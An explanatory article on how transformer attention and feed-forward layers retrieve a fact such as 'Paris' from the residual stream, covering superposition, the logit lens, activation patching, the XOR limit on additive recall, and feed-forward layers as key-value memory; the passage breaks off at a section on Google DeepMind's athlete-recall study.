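# How transformer feed-forward layers single out one fact in the residual stream

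## What happens inside a transformer when it completes "The capital of France is"?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. After "The capital of France is", a well-trained model gives "Paris" most of the probability, though the vectors inside the network may also carry information about related things, such as Tokyo, another capital, or the French language. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's outputs from its internal computations, studies how the network singles out Paris. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a rough division of labour between the two kinds of layer in a transformer. Attention layers move and combine information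 across positions in the text, while feed-forward layers transform the information at a single position and often retrieve facts.

### The residual stream

Suppose that each of the five words in the prompt is one token. (Real vocabularies are less tidy: Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026).) The model looks up a starting vector for each token in a table, the embedding, and from then on keeps one vector per position. This running vector is the residual stream. The network itself is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer, and both layers change the stream only by adding to it:

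x′ = x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + FeedForward(x′)

GPT-3 has 96 such blocks and 12,288 numbers in each position's vector, according to the essay *Transformers for software engineers*. Real models also rescale the vector before each layer. For any one input, this is little more than multiplying by a constant, so most analyses leave it out of their formulas.

This picture comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which treats the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A layer reads the stream by applying a matrix to it and writes by adding a vector back. That vector stays there unless a later layer writes its negative. If an early layer adds a trace of Tokyo at the last position and no later layer cancels it, the trace is still there when the model produces its answer.

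### Attention heads

The model predicts the next word from the vector at the last position, "is". The word "France" sits one position earlier, so information about France has to move, and only attention can move it. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and the layer's output is the sum of theirs. For position i, a head computes a query from the vector at that position, and a key and a value from the vector at each position j up to and including i:

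qᵢ = W_Q·xᵢ,  kⱼ = W_K·xⱼ,  vⱼ = W_V·xⱼ

It then compares the query with every key, turns the match scores into weights aⱼ that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions:

aⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

output = W_O·(a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aᵢvᵢ)

Here d is the number of entries in the query vector, often 64 or 128, and the fraction with the exponentials is the softmax function. If the match scores, already divided by √d, were 0, 2, 0, 4 and 0 for "The", "capital", "of", "France" and "is", the softmax would give "France" 84 percent of the weight, "capital" 11 percent and each of the others about 1.5 percent. The head would therefore write mostly the value vector for "France", and some of the one for "capital".

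Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head takes information from is separate from what it takes. The softmax is nonlinear, but it sets only the weights. Whatever the weights are, the head applies the same linear map to each position's vector xⱼ, giving W_O·W_V·xⱼ.

Word order matters because a position receives no information from later positions. In this prompt, "capital" comes before "France", so the vector at "France" may already contain information from the word "capital". It could not in "France's capital is", where "capital" comes after "France".

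### Feed-forward layers

A feed-forward layer works on each position alone. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function σ to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix:

FeedForward(x) = W_out·σ(W_in·x)

In the classic version, σ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each hidden unit, or neuron, has an input vector (a row of W_in) and an output vector (a column of W_out). If the dot product of the input vector with the stream is 3, the neuron adds three times its output vector to the stream, and if the dot product is −3, it adds nothing. Without the ReLU, the two matrices could be multiplied into one, and the layer would be a linear map.

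A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so GPT-3 has 49,152 per layer. The original design also added a constant, the bias, to each dot product, which shifted the point at which a neuron switches on. Many recent models omit biases, according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024). The primer also describes an influential interpretation of these layers as a memory, in which input vectors detect patterns and output vectors hold what the layer retrieves.

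Most current open models use a gated variant, SwiGLU, which Shazeer (2020) introduced in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. Each neuron now takes two dot products with the stream and multiplies them, after bending one of them with the Swish function:

activation = Swish(w_gate·x)·(w_in·x), where Swish(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z))

With an input reading of 3, a gate reading of 4 gives an activation of about 11.8, and a gate reading of −4 gives about −0.2. In the second case the gate is almost shut, whereas a ReLU gate would give exactly 0. The activations then go through W_out as before.

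The extra matrix adds parameters, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the parameter count the same. Log-perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) still fell from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with SwiGLU. Shazeer offered no explanation. In *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) attribute the advantage of gating to faster training, based on a theory of two-layer networks and experiments on larger ones. So the popularity of gates is weak evidence that models need multiplication to choose between facts.

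### From the last vector to a word

After the final block, the model multiplies the vector x at "is" by the unembedding matrix. This matrix has one row u for each token in the vocabulary, and the dot product u·x is that token's logit, or score. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, as it turned match scores into attention weights.

Each logit is a linear function of the last vector, and the last vector is a sum. So the logit of Paris is also a sum, with one term for the embedding, one for each attention head and one for each feed-forward layer. Researchers can therefore calculate how much any one component adds directly to the logit of Paris, or to the gap between that logit and another token's. The gap is usually more informative, as a small calculation in *Exploring the Residual Stream of Transformers for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yu, 2023) shows. Yu takes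 a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 1, 2 and 3 and adds different vectors to the stream. The token names below are added for illustration.

| Added to the logits of Tokyo, Rome, Paris | Resulting logits | Resulting probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1, 2, 3 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 6, 7, 8 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 |
| 1, 4, 5 | 2, 6, 8 | 0.002, 0.119, 0.878 |
| 4, 1, 5 | 5, 3, 8 | 0.047, 0.006, 0.946 |

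Raising all three logits by 5 leaves the probabilities unchanged. The last two additions both raise the Paris logit by 5, but the probability of Paris rises less when the logit for Rome, its closest rival, also rises by 4. A component that strongly promotes Paris may contribute nothing to the choice if it promotes the rivals equally.

### Directions and superposition

Researchers who analyze transformers usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the stream, and that the concept is more strongly present the more of that direction a vector contains. The best-known example comes from word vectors that predate transformers. Ferrando and colleagues recall that subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the one for "Madrid" and adding the one for "France" gives a vector close to "Paris". A layer checks for a concept by taking the dot product of the stream with the matching direction.

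A vector can hold several directions at once as their sum. This is called superposition, though many authors reserve the word for cases where a model has more directions than its vectors have dimensions. For example, a clock face has two dimensions but can hold three directions. Suppose three arrows of length one represent Paris, Tokyo and Rome, pointing to twelve, four and eight o'clock. The dot product of any arrow with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5, so a vector that contains only Paris gives a clear answer. Adding Tokyo in the same amount produces a vector that points to two o'clock, and its dot products are 0.5 with Paris, 0.5 with Tokyo and −1 with Rome. Paris and Tokyo are now tied, each at half the value it would have alone. If Rome is also added in the same amount, the three arrows cancel to zero.

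The crowding is much milder with thousands of dimensions. The number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the dimension, so a stream can hold many concepts with only slight interference between any two. *Transformers for software engineers* describes the idea that transformers exploit this as a suspicion. Ferrando and colleagues cite firmer but partial evidence: small artificial networks use superposition when each concept is rare in the training data, and there are signs of it in the early layers of a real language model.

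### Two selection problems

Paris has two different sets of rivals, and they call for different information. A small table of facts shows them:

| | capital | language | currency |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | French | euro |
| Japan | Tokyo | Japanese | yen |
| Italy | Rome | Italian | euro |

The prompt names a subject (France) and a relation (capital). In a table of facts with a row for each subject and a column for each relation, Paris is where France's row meets the capital column. Choosing Paris over Tokyo and Rome requires finding the right row within the capital column. This is selection by subject, since only the word "France" distinguishes Paris from the other capitals. The model must also choose Paris over other attributes in France's row, such as "French" and "euro". This is selection by relation, which depends on the word "capital".

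A mechanism may separate Paris from other capitals without separating it from other attributes of France, or the reverse. Suppose a head copies from "France" a bundle of everything associated with the country, so that Paris, French and euro all gain 5 points. Paris is now well ahead of Tokyo, but its distance from "euro" has not changed. A neuron that raises all capital cities moves Paris away from "euro" but not from Tokyo. Lyon and Bordeaux belong with "euro" because they are also attributes of France, under the relation "city in France". Yu tested this prompt on a 16-layer model and found that mostly attention layers widened the gap between Paris and London, while mostly feed-forward layers widened the gap between Paris and Bordeaux.

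### Reading and changing the stream

Most evidence about these mechanisms in trained models comes from two techniques. One is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the stream at an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last. nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* (2020) and tried it on GPT-2. Early layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, but by the middle of the network the model's final answer was often among the top candidates. The method can work because layers add to the stream instead of replacing it, which tends to keep a token's direction the same from one layer to the next.

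Belrose and colleagues found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where it works, a high rank for Paris shows only that Paris is readable at that point, and later layers may ignore or overwrite it. When Paris ranks low, the information may still be present in a form that matches no token's unembedding row.

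Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* proposes a correction, the Jacobian lens, which first multiplies the vector by the average effect that a small change at that layer has on the final layer. Outside tests have had mixed results. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, but in *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, the target token's median rank was roughly a hundred times worse with the new lens than with the old one.

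Activation patching tests whether the model uses what a vector contains. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with three runs. "The Eiffel Tower is in" produces Paris, and "The Colosseum is in" produces Rome. The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the vector at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output changes to Paris, that vector was sufficient to carry the difference. In their example, the vector at "Tower" in layer 20 ranks France first and Paris only third under the logit lens, yet patching it in changes the output from Rome to Paris. Knockout, or ablation, instead removes a component's output by replacing it with zeros, noise or its average over many prompts, and measures how far the right answer falls.

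Both interventions give causal evidence, but the results are easy to overinterpret. Patching a whole vector copies everything in it, so the result shows where the information is but not which direction mattered or what later layers did with it. Zeros and noise can put the network in states it never reaches on ordinary text. Later components also sometimes compensate for a missing one, an effect called self-repair, so a component may have contributed even if knocking it out changes little.

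Narrower patches avoid part of the difficulty. In the Jacobian lens work, the Anthropic team swapped only the France direction for the China direction and left the rest of the vector alone. With the same swap in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, the model answered with China's capital, language and continent, so the swap had changed the subject but kept the relation. Of 192 such swaps across countries, months, animals and number words, 76 made the expected answer the model's top prediction, and 101 did so at double strength. Countries swapped most reliably, and failures were concentrated where the original concept was only weakly present in the stream.

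## Why can a weighted sum and a linear map fail to single out one fact?

In May 2026, HenryNdubuaku, in *Show HN*, introduced a small model called Needle to readers of the forum Hacker News. Needle turns requests such as "set a timer for 1 hour" into commands for software, and it has attention layers but no feed-forward layers. A commenter, krackers, wondered whether transformers need feed-forward layers at all. Asked for the capital of France, perhaps a model could take "Paris" straight from a value vector. Majromax, another commenter, objected that a value vector is only the result of a matrix multiplication, and that attention can only average such vectors. krackers then put the difficulty more precisely. A head might fetch from "capital" a value vector that holds all the world's capitals, but something would still have to keep Paris and suppress the others. (krackers also suggested a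 one-hot code that boosts Paris, but saw that the network would still have to choose the right code.)

Needle has a different task, so it does not settle the question. HenryNdubuaku argues for dropping feed-forward layers because a model need not memorize facts already in its input. But a model that completes "The capital of France is" has to get Paris from its weights. Adding and averaging are enough to do this for some facts, including this one, but provably fail for others.

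### Attention with fixed weights

If a head's attention weights stay the same whichever country and relation the prompt names, its output is a fixed weighted average of linear maps of the inputs. This is what Majromax meant.

Suppose a head gives half its weight to "capital" and half to "France", and the mapped vector for "capital" would add 6 points to the logit of every capital city at full weight. At a weight of one half, Tokyo, Rome and Paris each gain 3 points. At a weight of 0.9, they would each gain 5.4. Paris and Tokyo remain tied whatever the weight, which is the problem that worried krackers.

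But the head also takes something from "France". If the mapped vector for "France" scores 6 for Paris and 0 for Tokyo, Paris gains another 3 points and wins by 6 to 3. Tokyo is still in the vector, with a lower score. The weakness of this method is that the contribution from "France" doesn't depend on the relation, nor does the contribution from "capital" depend on the country.

Adding more heads and attention layers does not remove this weakness while the attention weights stay fixed, because sums and compositions of linear maps are linear. Elhage and colleagues use this fact to analyze models that have only attention layers. They run the model once to record its attention weights, then run it again with those weights frozen, which makes the logits a linear function of the input tokens. Their method describes one prompt at a time, since another prompt may produce different weights. The proof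 that follows makes the stronger assumption that the weights are the same for every subject and relation, so it does not cover attention weights that depend on the relation.

### Four facts that no sum can get right

Under that assumption, the last vector is the sum of a part that comes from the subject, a part that comes from the relation and a part that is the same for every prompt. The logit of an answer is its dot product with this sum, so it splits in the same way. For answer a, subject s and relation r,

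score(a) = f(a, s) + g(a, r)

where f is what the subject adds to the answer's score and g is what the relation adds. The constant part can go into either of them.

The proof allows f and g to be any tables of numbers, so it holds regardless of how many dimensions the vector has or how many features share them. It also covers a network whose feed-forward layers process the subject and the relation separately, however elaborately, before the model adds the results. The formula lacks only a term that depends on the subject and the relation together.

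Now take two people. Person A was born in Paris and died in London, and person B was born in London and died in Paris. For the model to answer all four questions correctly, Paris must win two of them:

A, born: f(Paris, A) + g(Paris, born) > f(London, A) + g(London, born)

B, died: f(Paris, B) + g(Paris, died) > f(London, B) + g(London, died)

And London must win the other two:

A, died: f(London, A) + g(London, died) > f(Paris, A) + g(Paris, died)

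B, born: f(London, B) + g(London, born) > f(Paris, B) + g(Paris, born)

Adding the two inequalities that Paris must win gives

f(Paris, A) + f(Paris, B) + g(Paris, born) + g(Paris, died) > f(London, A) + f(London, B) + g(London, born) + g(London, died)

Adding the two that London must win gives the same expressions with the inequality reversed. The two results contradict each other, so no choice of f and g gets all four answers right.

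It can get three right, at the expense of the fourth. In this example, person A favours neither city, person B favours London by 2 points, "born" favours Paris by 1 and "died" favours London by 1:

| Question | Right answer | Paris's lead over London | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, born | Paris | 0 + 1 = 1 | right by 1 |
| A, died | London | 0 − 1 = −1 | right by 1 |
| B, born | London | −2 + 1 = −1 | right by 1 |
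| B, died | Paris | −2 − 1 = −3 | wrong by 3 |

The right answers' leads over the wrong ones add up to zero whatever the numbers are, so training cannot change this. If the four questions are equally common and Paris and London are the only candidates, the usual training loss is lowest when every lead is zero and the model gives each city a 50 percent probability on every question.

Computer scientists know this as the XOR problem, after the "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. London is the right answer when exactly one of "the person is B" and "the question is about death" holds. *Logical Activation Functions* (2021) traces the criticism that a single layer cannot solve XOR to Minsky and Papert in 1969, and adds that one hidden layer of ReLU neurons can. Two neurons are enough. Let t be the number of statements that hold, which is 0 for A's birth, 1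 for A's death, 1 for B's birth and 2 for B's death. Then

ReLU(t) − 2·ReLU(t − 1)

equals 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the model can answer London when the result is 1 and Paris when it is 0. The neuron that computes ReLU(t − 1) is active only when both statements hold. It supplies the missing term, the one that depends on person and relation together.

Such crossings occur in real facts. Argentina beat West Germany in the 1986 football World Cup final, and West Germany beat Argentina in the 1990 final. With the year as the subject and "winner" and "runner-up" as the relations, these results give four facts with the same structure as the births and deaths.

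### Longer loops

Two people who swap cities are only the shortest case. To find the general condition for two relations, take anyone who was born in one city and died in another, and add the inequality for their birthplace to the one for their place of death. The person's own contributions cancel, which leaves

g(birthplace, born) − g(birthplace, died) > g(place of death, born) − g(place of death, died)

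Each side depends on only one city and measures how much more "born" adds to that city's score than "died" does. So adding can work only if all cities can be ranked in one list with everybody's birthplace above their place of death. When such a list exists, some choice of f and g gets every answer right.

Three people can rule out a list even if no two of them swap cities. If one goes from Paris to London, one from London to Rome and one from Rome to Paris, the list must place Paris above London, London above Rome and Rome above Paris, which is impossible.

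On the other hand, two relations can share an answer without causing trouble. Suppose that A was born in Paris and died in London, while B was born in London and died in Rome. London is now a birthplace and a place of death, but the list Paris, London, Rome meets the condition. These scores, with the person's contribution first and the relation's second, answer every question correctly:

| Question | Paris | London | Rome |
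|---|---|---|---|
| A, born | 3 + 5 = **8** | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| A, died | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 + 3 = **6** | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| B, born | 0 + 5 = 5 | 3 + 3 = **6** | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| B, died | 0 + 0 = 0 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 5 = **8** |

The unequal contributions matter here. If every contribution were 3, Paris and London would tie on the question of where A was born.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial facts in its main experiments that rule out such a list. Each relation randomly matches 4,096 subjects one-to-one with the same 4,096 answers. If births and deaths worked like this, the birthplaces and the places of death would be the same set of cities, so the birthplaces could not be higher on the list, on average, than the places of death. Adding must therefore fail for some of these facts, in any number of dimensions.

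Ravfogel and colleagues gave their models a feed-forward layer, which in principle removes the obstacle. But when the vectors had too few dimensions, the models failed to choose the right relation. With 16 relations and 48 dimensions, a model got 59 percent of the facts right, and 84 percent of its errors were another attribute of the right subject, compared with 0.37 percent if wrong answers were random. These errors come from crowding, which is a separate problem from the limit on sums.

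### Why softmax and normalization do not rescue the ranking

The final softmax, applied after the last sum, is nonlinear, but it cannot change which answer comes first because a larger logit always gets a larger probability. In the question of where B died, London's logit was wrongly 3 higher than Paris's, so softmax makes London e³, or about 20, times as likely as Paris.

The final normalization is nonlinear too. RMSNorm, a common version, divides the last vector by a measure of its length. The scores become

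score(a) = (f(a, s) + g(a, r)) / σ(s, r)

The divisor σ has the joint dependence on subject and relation that the sum lacked. But σ is positive and the same for every answer, so dividing by it also leaves the order of the answers unchanged. Layer normalization, the older version, first subtracts the vector's mean from each entry. That step is linear, so the scores keep the same form.

There is an exception when the model adds a different constant to each answer's score after the division. Then the size of σ can decide which answer wins. Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*, solve XOR this way. Applied to the two people, their construction has four steps:

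1. Place the four questions at the corners of a square, with A's birth at (0, 0), B's death at (1, 1), A's death at (0, 1) and B's birth at (1, 0).
2. Turn the square by 45 degrees and set every point's height to 0.5. The questions with the answer Paris both land on (0, 0.5), and those with the answer London land on (−0.71, 0.5) and (0.71, 0.5).
3. Divide each point by its distance from the origin. The Paris questions now have a height of 1, and the London questions have a height of 0.58.
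4. Compare the height with a constant such as 0.8.

Only the division in the third step is nonlinear. Layer normalization usually adds a learned shift after the division, and this shift could supply the constant at the end of a real model. A model with RMSNorm and no biases adds no such constant after its final normalization.

Normalization also happens inside the network, before each layer reads the stream, and more linear maps follow it there. So a transformer without feed-forward layers is not strictly linear, even when its attention weights are fixed. Ni and colleagues prove that a network of only linear maps and layer normalization can learn any labels for m examples with just three neurons per layer. But the number of layers in their construction grows in proportion to m, so a network of about a hundred blocks is unlikely to store thousands of facts this way. The proof is not evidence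 that language models choose between facts like this.

### When adding is enough

France's capital is easier to single out than the births and deaths. In the table of countries with their capitals, languages and currencies, no answer appears in two columns, since no capital is also a language or a currency. Adding always works in such a table. If "France" raises the score of everything in its row and "capital" raises the score of everything in its column, Paris is the only entry that gets both contributions. This solves both selection problems, because "France" puts Paris ahead of Tokyo and "capital" puts it ahead of "euro".

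*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) reports this kind of additive recall in trained models and compares it to a test for divisibility by 6. One circuit gives a number a point if it is divisible by 2, and a separate circuit gives it a point if it is divisible by 3. Neither circuit tests for divisibility by 6. With a threshold of 1.5, the number 12 passes with two points, while 8 and 9 fail with one point each. The test is an AND, which a sum and a threshold can compute, whereas the births and deaths require XOR.

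Addition can also work with few dimensions. Ravfogel and colleagues construct a one-layer transformer that recalls every fact without a feed-forward layer when each fact has its own answer. Each subject and each relation has a code of 1s and −1s. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, the subject codes need 72 entries and the relation codes 24. A subject's vector holds its code in the first 72 places and zeros elsewhere, and a relation's vector holds its code in the last 24. The answer's vector is the two codes side by side. Attention averages the subject and relation vectors with equal weights, and the value matrix doubles the result, which gives exactly the right answer's vector. The dot product of this vector with itself is 96, and with any other answer's vector it is at most 90. So 96 dimensions are enough to recall 65,536 facts by addition alone.

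Coming first is not the same as being probable, though. Suppose that "capital" raises Paris and 194 other capitals, and that "France" raises Paris and 50 other things to do with France. That makes 245 candidates, and the 244 rivals of Paris each get one push. If Paris leads every rival by L points, the softmax over these candidates gives it a probability of

1 / (1 + 244·e^(−L))

| Push from each word | Extra for Paris when both words occur | Logit of Paris | Logit of each rival | Probability of Paris |
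|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 7.6% |
| 8 | 0 | 16 | 8 | 92.4% |
| 3 | 5 | 11 | 3 | 92.4% |

With pushes of 3, Paris is 20 times as likely as any single rival, but there are so many rivals that together they have most of the probability. Larger pushes would give Paris most of it, and they require only larger weights. For these candidates, an extra 5 points for Paris when "France" and "capital" occur together would do the same, but this bonus requires a nonlinearity because it depends on both words at once.

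Chughtai and colleagues speculate that training might favour the additive route for two reasons. Several simple circuits may be easier to learn than one that computes the answer in more steps. The softmax also exaggerates differences between scores, so raising many wrong answers adds little to the loss as long as the right one ends up well ahead. In the example with pushes of 8, each rival's score rises by 8, but its probability is only 0.03 percent.

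Adding has weaknesses even on easy facts. It leaves wrong answers in the stream, so the last vector in this example still contains Tokyo, and a later computation that needed only Paris would have to account for that. Adding also fails if both words raise a wrong answer as much as the right one. For example, if "capital" raised former capitals as much as present ones, "Turkey" and "capital" together would raise Istanbul as much as Ankara.

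With fixed attention weights, facts that cross therefore require a nonlinearity that combines subject and relation. For facts like the capital of France, addition already gives the right answer the highest score, and the nonlinearity only increases its lead. A model's success on capitals is therefore not enough to show whether it has such a nonlinearity.

### Skip-trigram errors

A similar limitation produces visible mistakes in very small models. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers. They describe much of what these models learn as skip-trigrams, patterns in which an earlier word and the current word together suggest the next one. For example, "keep" followed later by "in" suggests "mind", as in "keep it in mind", while "keep" and "at" suggest "bay", as in "keep them at bay".

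A head stores such a pattern in two separate parts. The current word affects how much attention "keep" receives, and "keep" determines which next words gain from that attention. For an earlier word a, a current word b and a next word c, the head's effect is roughly a product:

effect(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b)·f₂(a, c)

No factor contains both b and c, so the head cannot link "in" with "mind" and "at" with "bay". Suppose "keep" adds 5 points to both "mind" and "bay", multiplied by a weight of 0.8 from "in" and 0.6 from "at". Both words then gain 4 points after "in" and 3 after "at". A head that raises "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must therefore also raise "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Making "keep" add more to "mind" than to "bay" would not help, because "mind" would then gain more after both prepositions.

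Elhage and colleagues call these side effects bugs and found them often, but did not measure how much they harm the model's performance. They think the tradeoff is probably worthwhile overall. The rest of the model can also compensate by adding to the logits. The current word affects the logits directly, without passing through any head, so "in" can raise "mind" a little and "at" can raise "bay". "Mind" is then the word that both "keep" and "in" raise, just as "Paris" is the word that both "France" and "capital" raise.

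This remedy fails if the current word should have an effect only when the earlier word is present. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) describes an artificial task of this type. If the token 0 has occurred, 4 should follow 1 and 5 should follow 2, but without the 0 the model should favour no particular token. One head cannot learn both patterns, but two heads can. The first always attends to the current token and makes 4 more likely after 1, or 5 more likely after 2. The second attends to a 0 if there is one and writes nothing, which leaves the first head's output unchanged. Otherwise it attends to the current token and cancels the first head's output by writing its exact opposite.

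Together the heads can compute a conditional without a feed-forward layer because the second head's attention weights change with the input. Anthropic presents the result as preliminary and notes that the heads' roles are less neatly separated in trained models, where each head handles some of the skip-trigrams.

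## How can a feed-forward layer look up "Paris" with a one-hot switch?

The one-hot code from the Hacker News discussion starts with a tie. Suppose that Paris, Tokyo and Washington all have the same logit. Adding g times the vector (1, 0, 0) raises only the logit of Paris, and the softmax then gives Paris a probability of

e^g / (e^g + 2)

With two rivals, a gain of 2 gives Paris a probability of 78.7 percent, and a gain of 10 gives it 99.99 percent. Even with 194 rivals, a gain of 10 gives Paris 99.1 percent, so the commenter's suggested gain of 10,000 is far more than necessary.

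As the commenter saw, the network must still choose the right vector. "Japan" calls for (0, 1, 0), and a model that always added (1, 0, 0) would answer "Paris" for every country. A single neuron can make the choice for Paris by detecting that France and capital are both present, without having to separate Paris from a mixture of capitals.

### A neuron for France and capital

Suppose that attention has brought information from both words to the last position. The vector there now contains one unit of a France direction and one unit of a capital direction, at right angles to each other. If a neuron's input vector is the sum of the two directions and its bias is −1.5, its activation is

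ReLU(France + capital − 1.5)

| Subject and relation | Before the ReLU | Activation | Added to the logit of Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, capital | 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Japan, capital | 0 + 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| France, language | 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Japan, language | 0 + 0 − 1.5 = −1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The last column assumes that the output vector is 20 times the Paris direction, so an activation of 0.5 produces a gain of 10. A second neuron can do the same for Japan and Tokyo, and a third for the United States and Washington. For "The capital of France is", the three activations are (0.5, 0, 0). This is the one-hot switch, and it needs no separate selection step because each neuron turns on only when its input exceeds its own threshold.

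Such neurons solve both selection problems, since the France neuron stays off if either the subject or the relation is wrong. They also handle the questions about births and deaths that addition could not. With one neuron for each combination of person and event, the right city leads by 10 points on all four questions.

Applying a ReLU directly to the stream would not have this effect. Imagine a stream with a separate entry for each concept, in which France and capital are at 1 and Paris and Tokyo are both at 3. The ReLU leaves all these numbers as they are. Adding a threshold does not help, because each entry of the result depends on only one entry of the input, so Paris comes out the same whether the subject is France or Japan. The first matrix of the feed-forward layer solves this by combining France and capital into one number before the ReLU acts. The second matrix then links the neuron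 to Paris, which need not have been in the stream at all. (Picking out an answer that is already there takes a different arrangement of weights.)

Gated layers can detect a pair of features without a bias. If a SwiGLU neuron's gate vector is four times the France direction and its input vector is the capital direction, its activation is Swish(4)·1, or about 3.9, when both are present. If either is missing, one factor is zero, so the activation is zero.

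### Feed-forward layers as key-value memory

A layer full of such neurons works as a memory, with the input vectors as keys and the output vectors as values. Geva, Schuster and colleagues developed this interpretation in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) and tested it on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They took 160 of the model's 65,536 neurons, collected the 25 text fragments that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. For example, one neuron responded to military texts that ended in "base" or "bases", and another to passages about television shows.

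The evidence about the output vectors was weaker. Geva and colleagues compared the token that each output vector promotes most with the word that followed the neuron's strongest trigger. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers. In the upper layers the match rate rose to 3.5 percent, which is low but far above the 0.0004 percent expected by chance.

A typical input also activated between 10 and 50 percent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, or roughly 400 to 2,000, whereas a one-hot switch would activate only one. In at least 68 percent of cases, the token that the layer promoted most was not the top token of any single neuron. So the key-value picture describes individual neurons, but the layer's output is usually a blend of their contributions.

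Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) found in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* that output vectors often promote a whole group of related tokens. One in GPT-2 promotes "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi". They also found that layers mostly raise tokens' logits and seldom lower them. In a 24-layer GPT-2, each of a layer's ten strongest neurons added, on average, 1.3 to the logit of a token that was taking the lead for good, and 0.1 to the logit of a leading token that was about to fall far behind. The old leader lost its place mainly because another token gained more, much as the France neuron raises the logit of "Paris" without changing that of "Tokyo".

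Researchers still use this picture. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the neurons with the output of sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to split activations into meaningful parts.

### The cost of one neuron per fact

GPT-3 has about 4.7 million neurons, so with one neuron per fact it could store at most 4.7 million facts, and storing that many would leave no neurons for anything else. Each fact would also use 24,576 weights, half in the neuron's input vector and half in its output vector, even though picking one token out of 50,000 requires only about 16 bits of information.

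Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) use even more neurons in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*. They assign three neurons to every combination of a subject and a possible answer, so that the layer can recall any part of a fact from the other two. The neuron that recalls the answer adds its readings for the subject and the relation, then squares the sum. If both match, it outputs 2² = 4. Each wrong answer gets 1 point from a neuron that matches only the subject and 1 from a neuron that matches only the relation, so the right answer wins 4 to 2 without a threshold. With 4,096 subjects and 4,096 answers, the layer needs 50 million neurons. Huang and colleagues chose this design because it is easy to analyze, and note that much smaller ones are possible if the vectors for different words may overlap.

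A layer can also use several neurons to detect each pair of features, with each neuron helping to detect many pairs. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) studies a general version of the problem, the universal AND, in which a layer must detect every pair of features that are present together. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs. Suppose a layer has only 1,000 neurons, each of which reads 100 randomly chosen features and is active when at least two of them are present. About ten neurons will read both France and capital, and only those ten are active when no other features are present. Let each neuron's output vector be the sum of the answers to all the pairs it reads. Then all ten neurons add Paris, but only about one of them also reads Japan and adds Tokyo. The layer's output therefore contains roughly ten times as much Paris as Tokyo (ignoring any overlap between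 the answers' directions), even though every neuron reads thousands of pairs.

This works only if few features are present at once. With 30 present, each neuron would read three of them on average, and most of the layer would be active.

The exact first-layer weights seem to matter little. In *Compressed Computation* (2025), a small model trained on the universal AND problem learned a similar pattern of output weights even when its first layer was frozen at random values. A more structured first layer reduced the error only by a constant factor.

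According to *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), computing m features requires about √m neurons, and that many are enough, so a million pairs would take on the order of 1,000 neurons. This is plausible because two layers of 1,000 neurons have a million connections between them, or one per pair. Representing features without computing them takes exponentially fewer neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that this comparison concerns networks that can compute every task in a given family. A particular set of facts with regularities to exploit might therefore need fewer neurons.

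### Hash and lookup

In *Fact Finding* (2023), a series of posts, Google DeepMind's interpretability team looked for pair detectors in Pythia 2.8B, a trained open language model. The team studied how the model recalls whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. Each pair was the two halves of an athlete's name. "Michael" and "Jordan" are both common names, and they indicate basketball only when they appear together.

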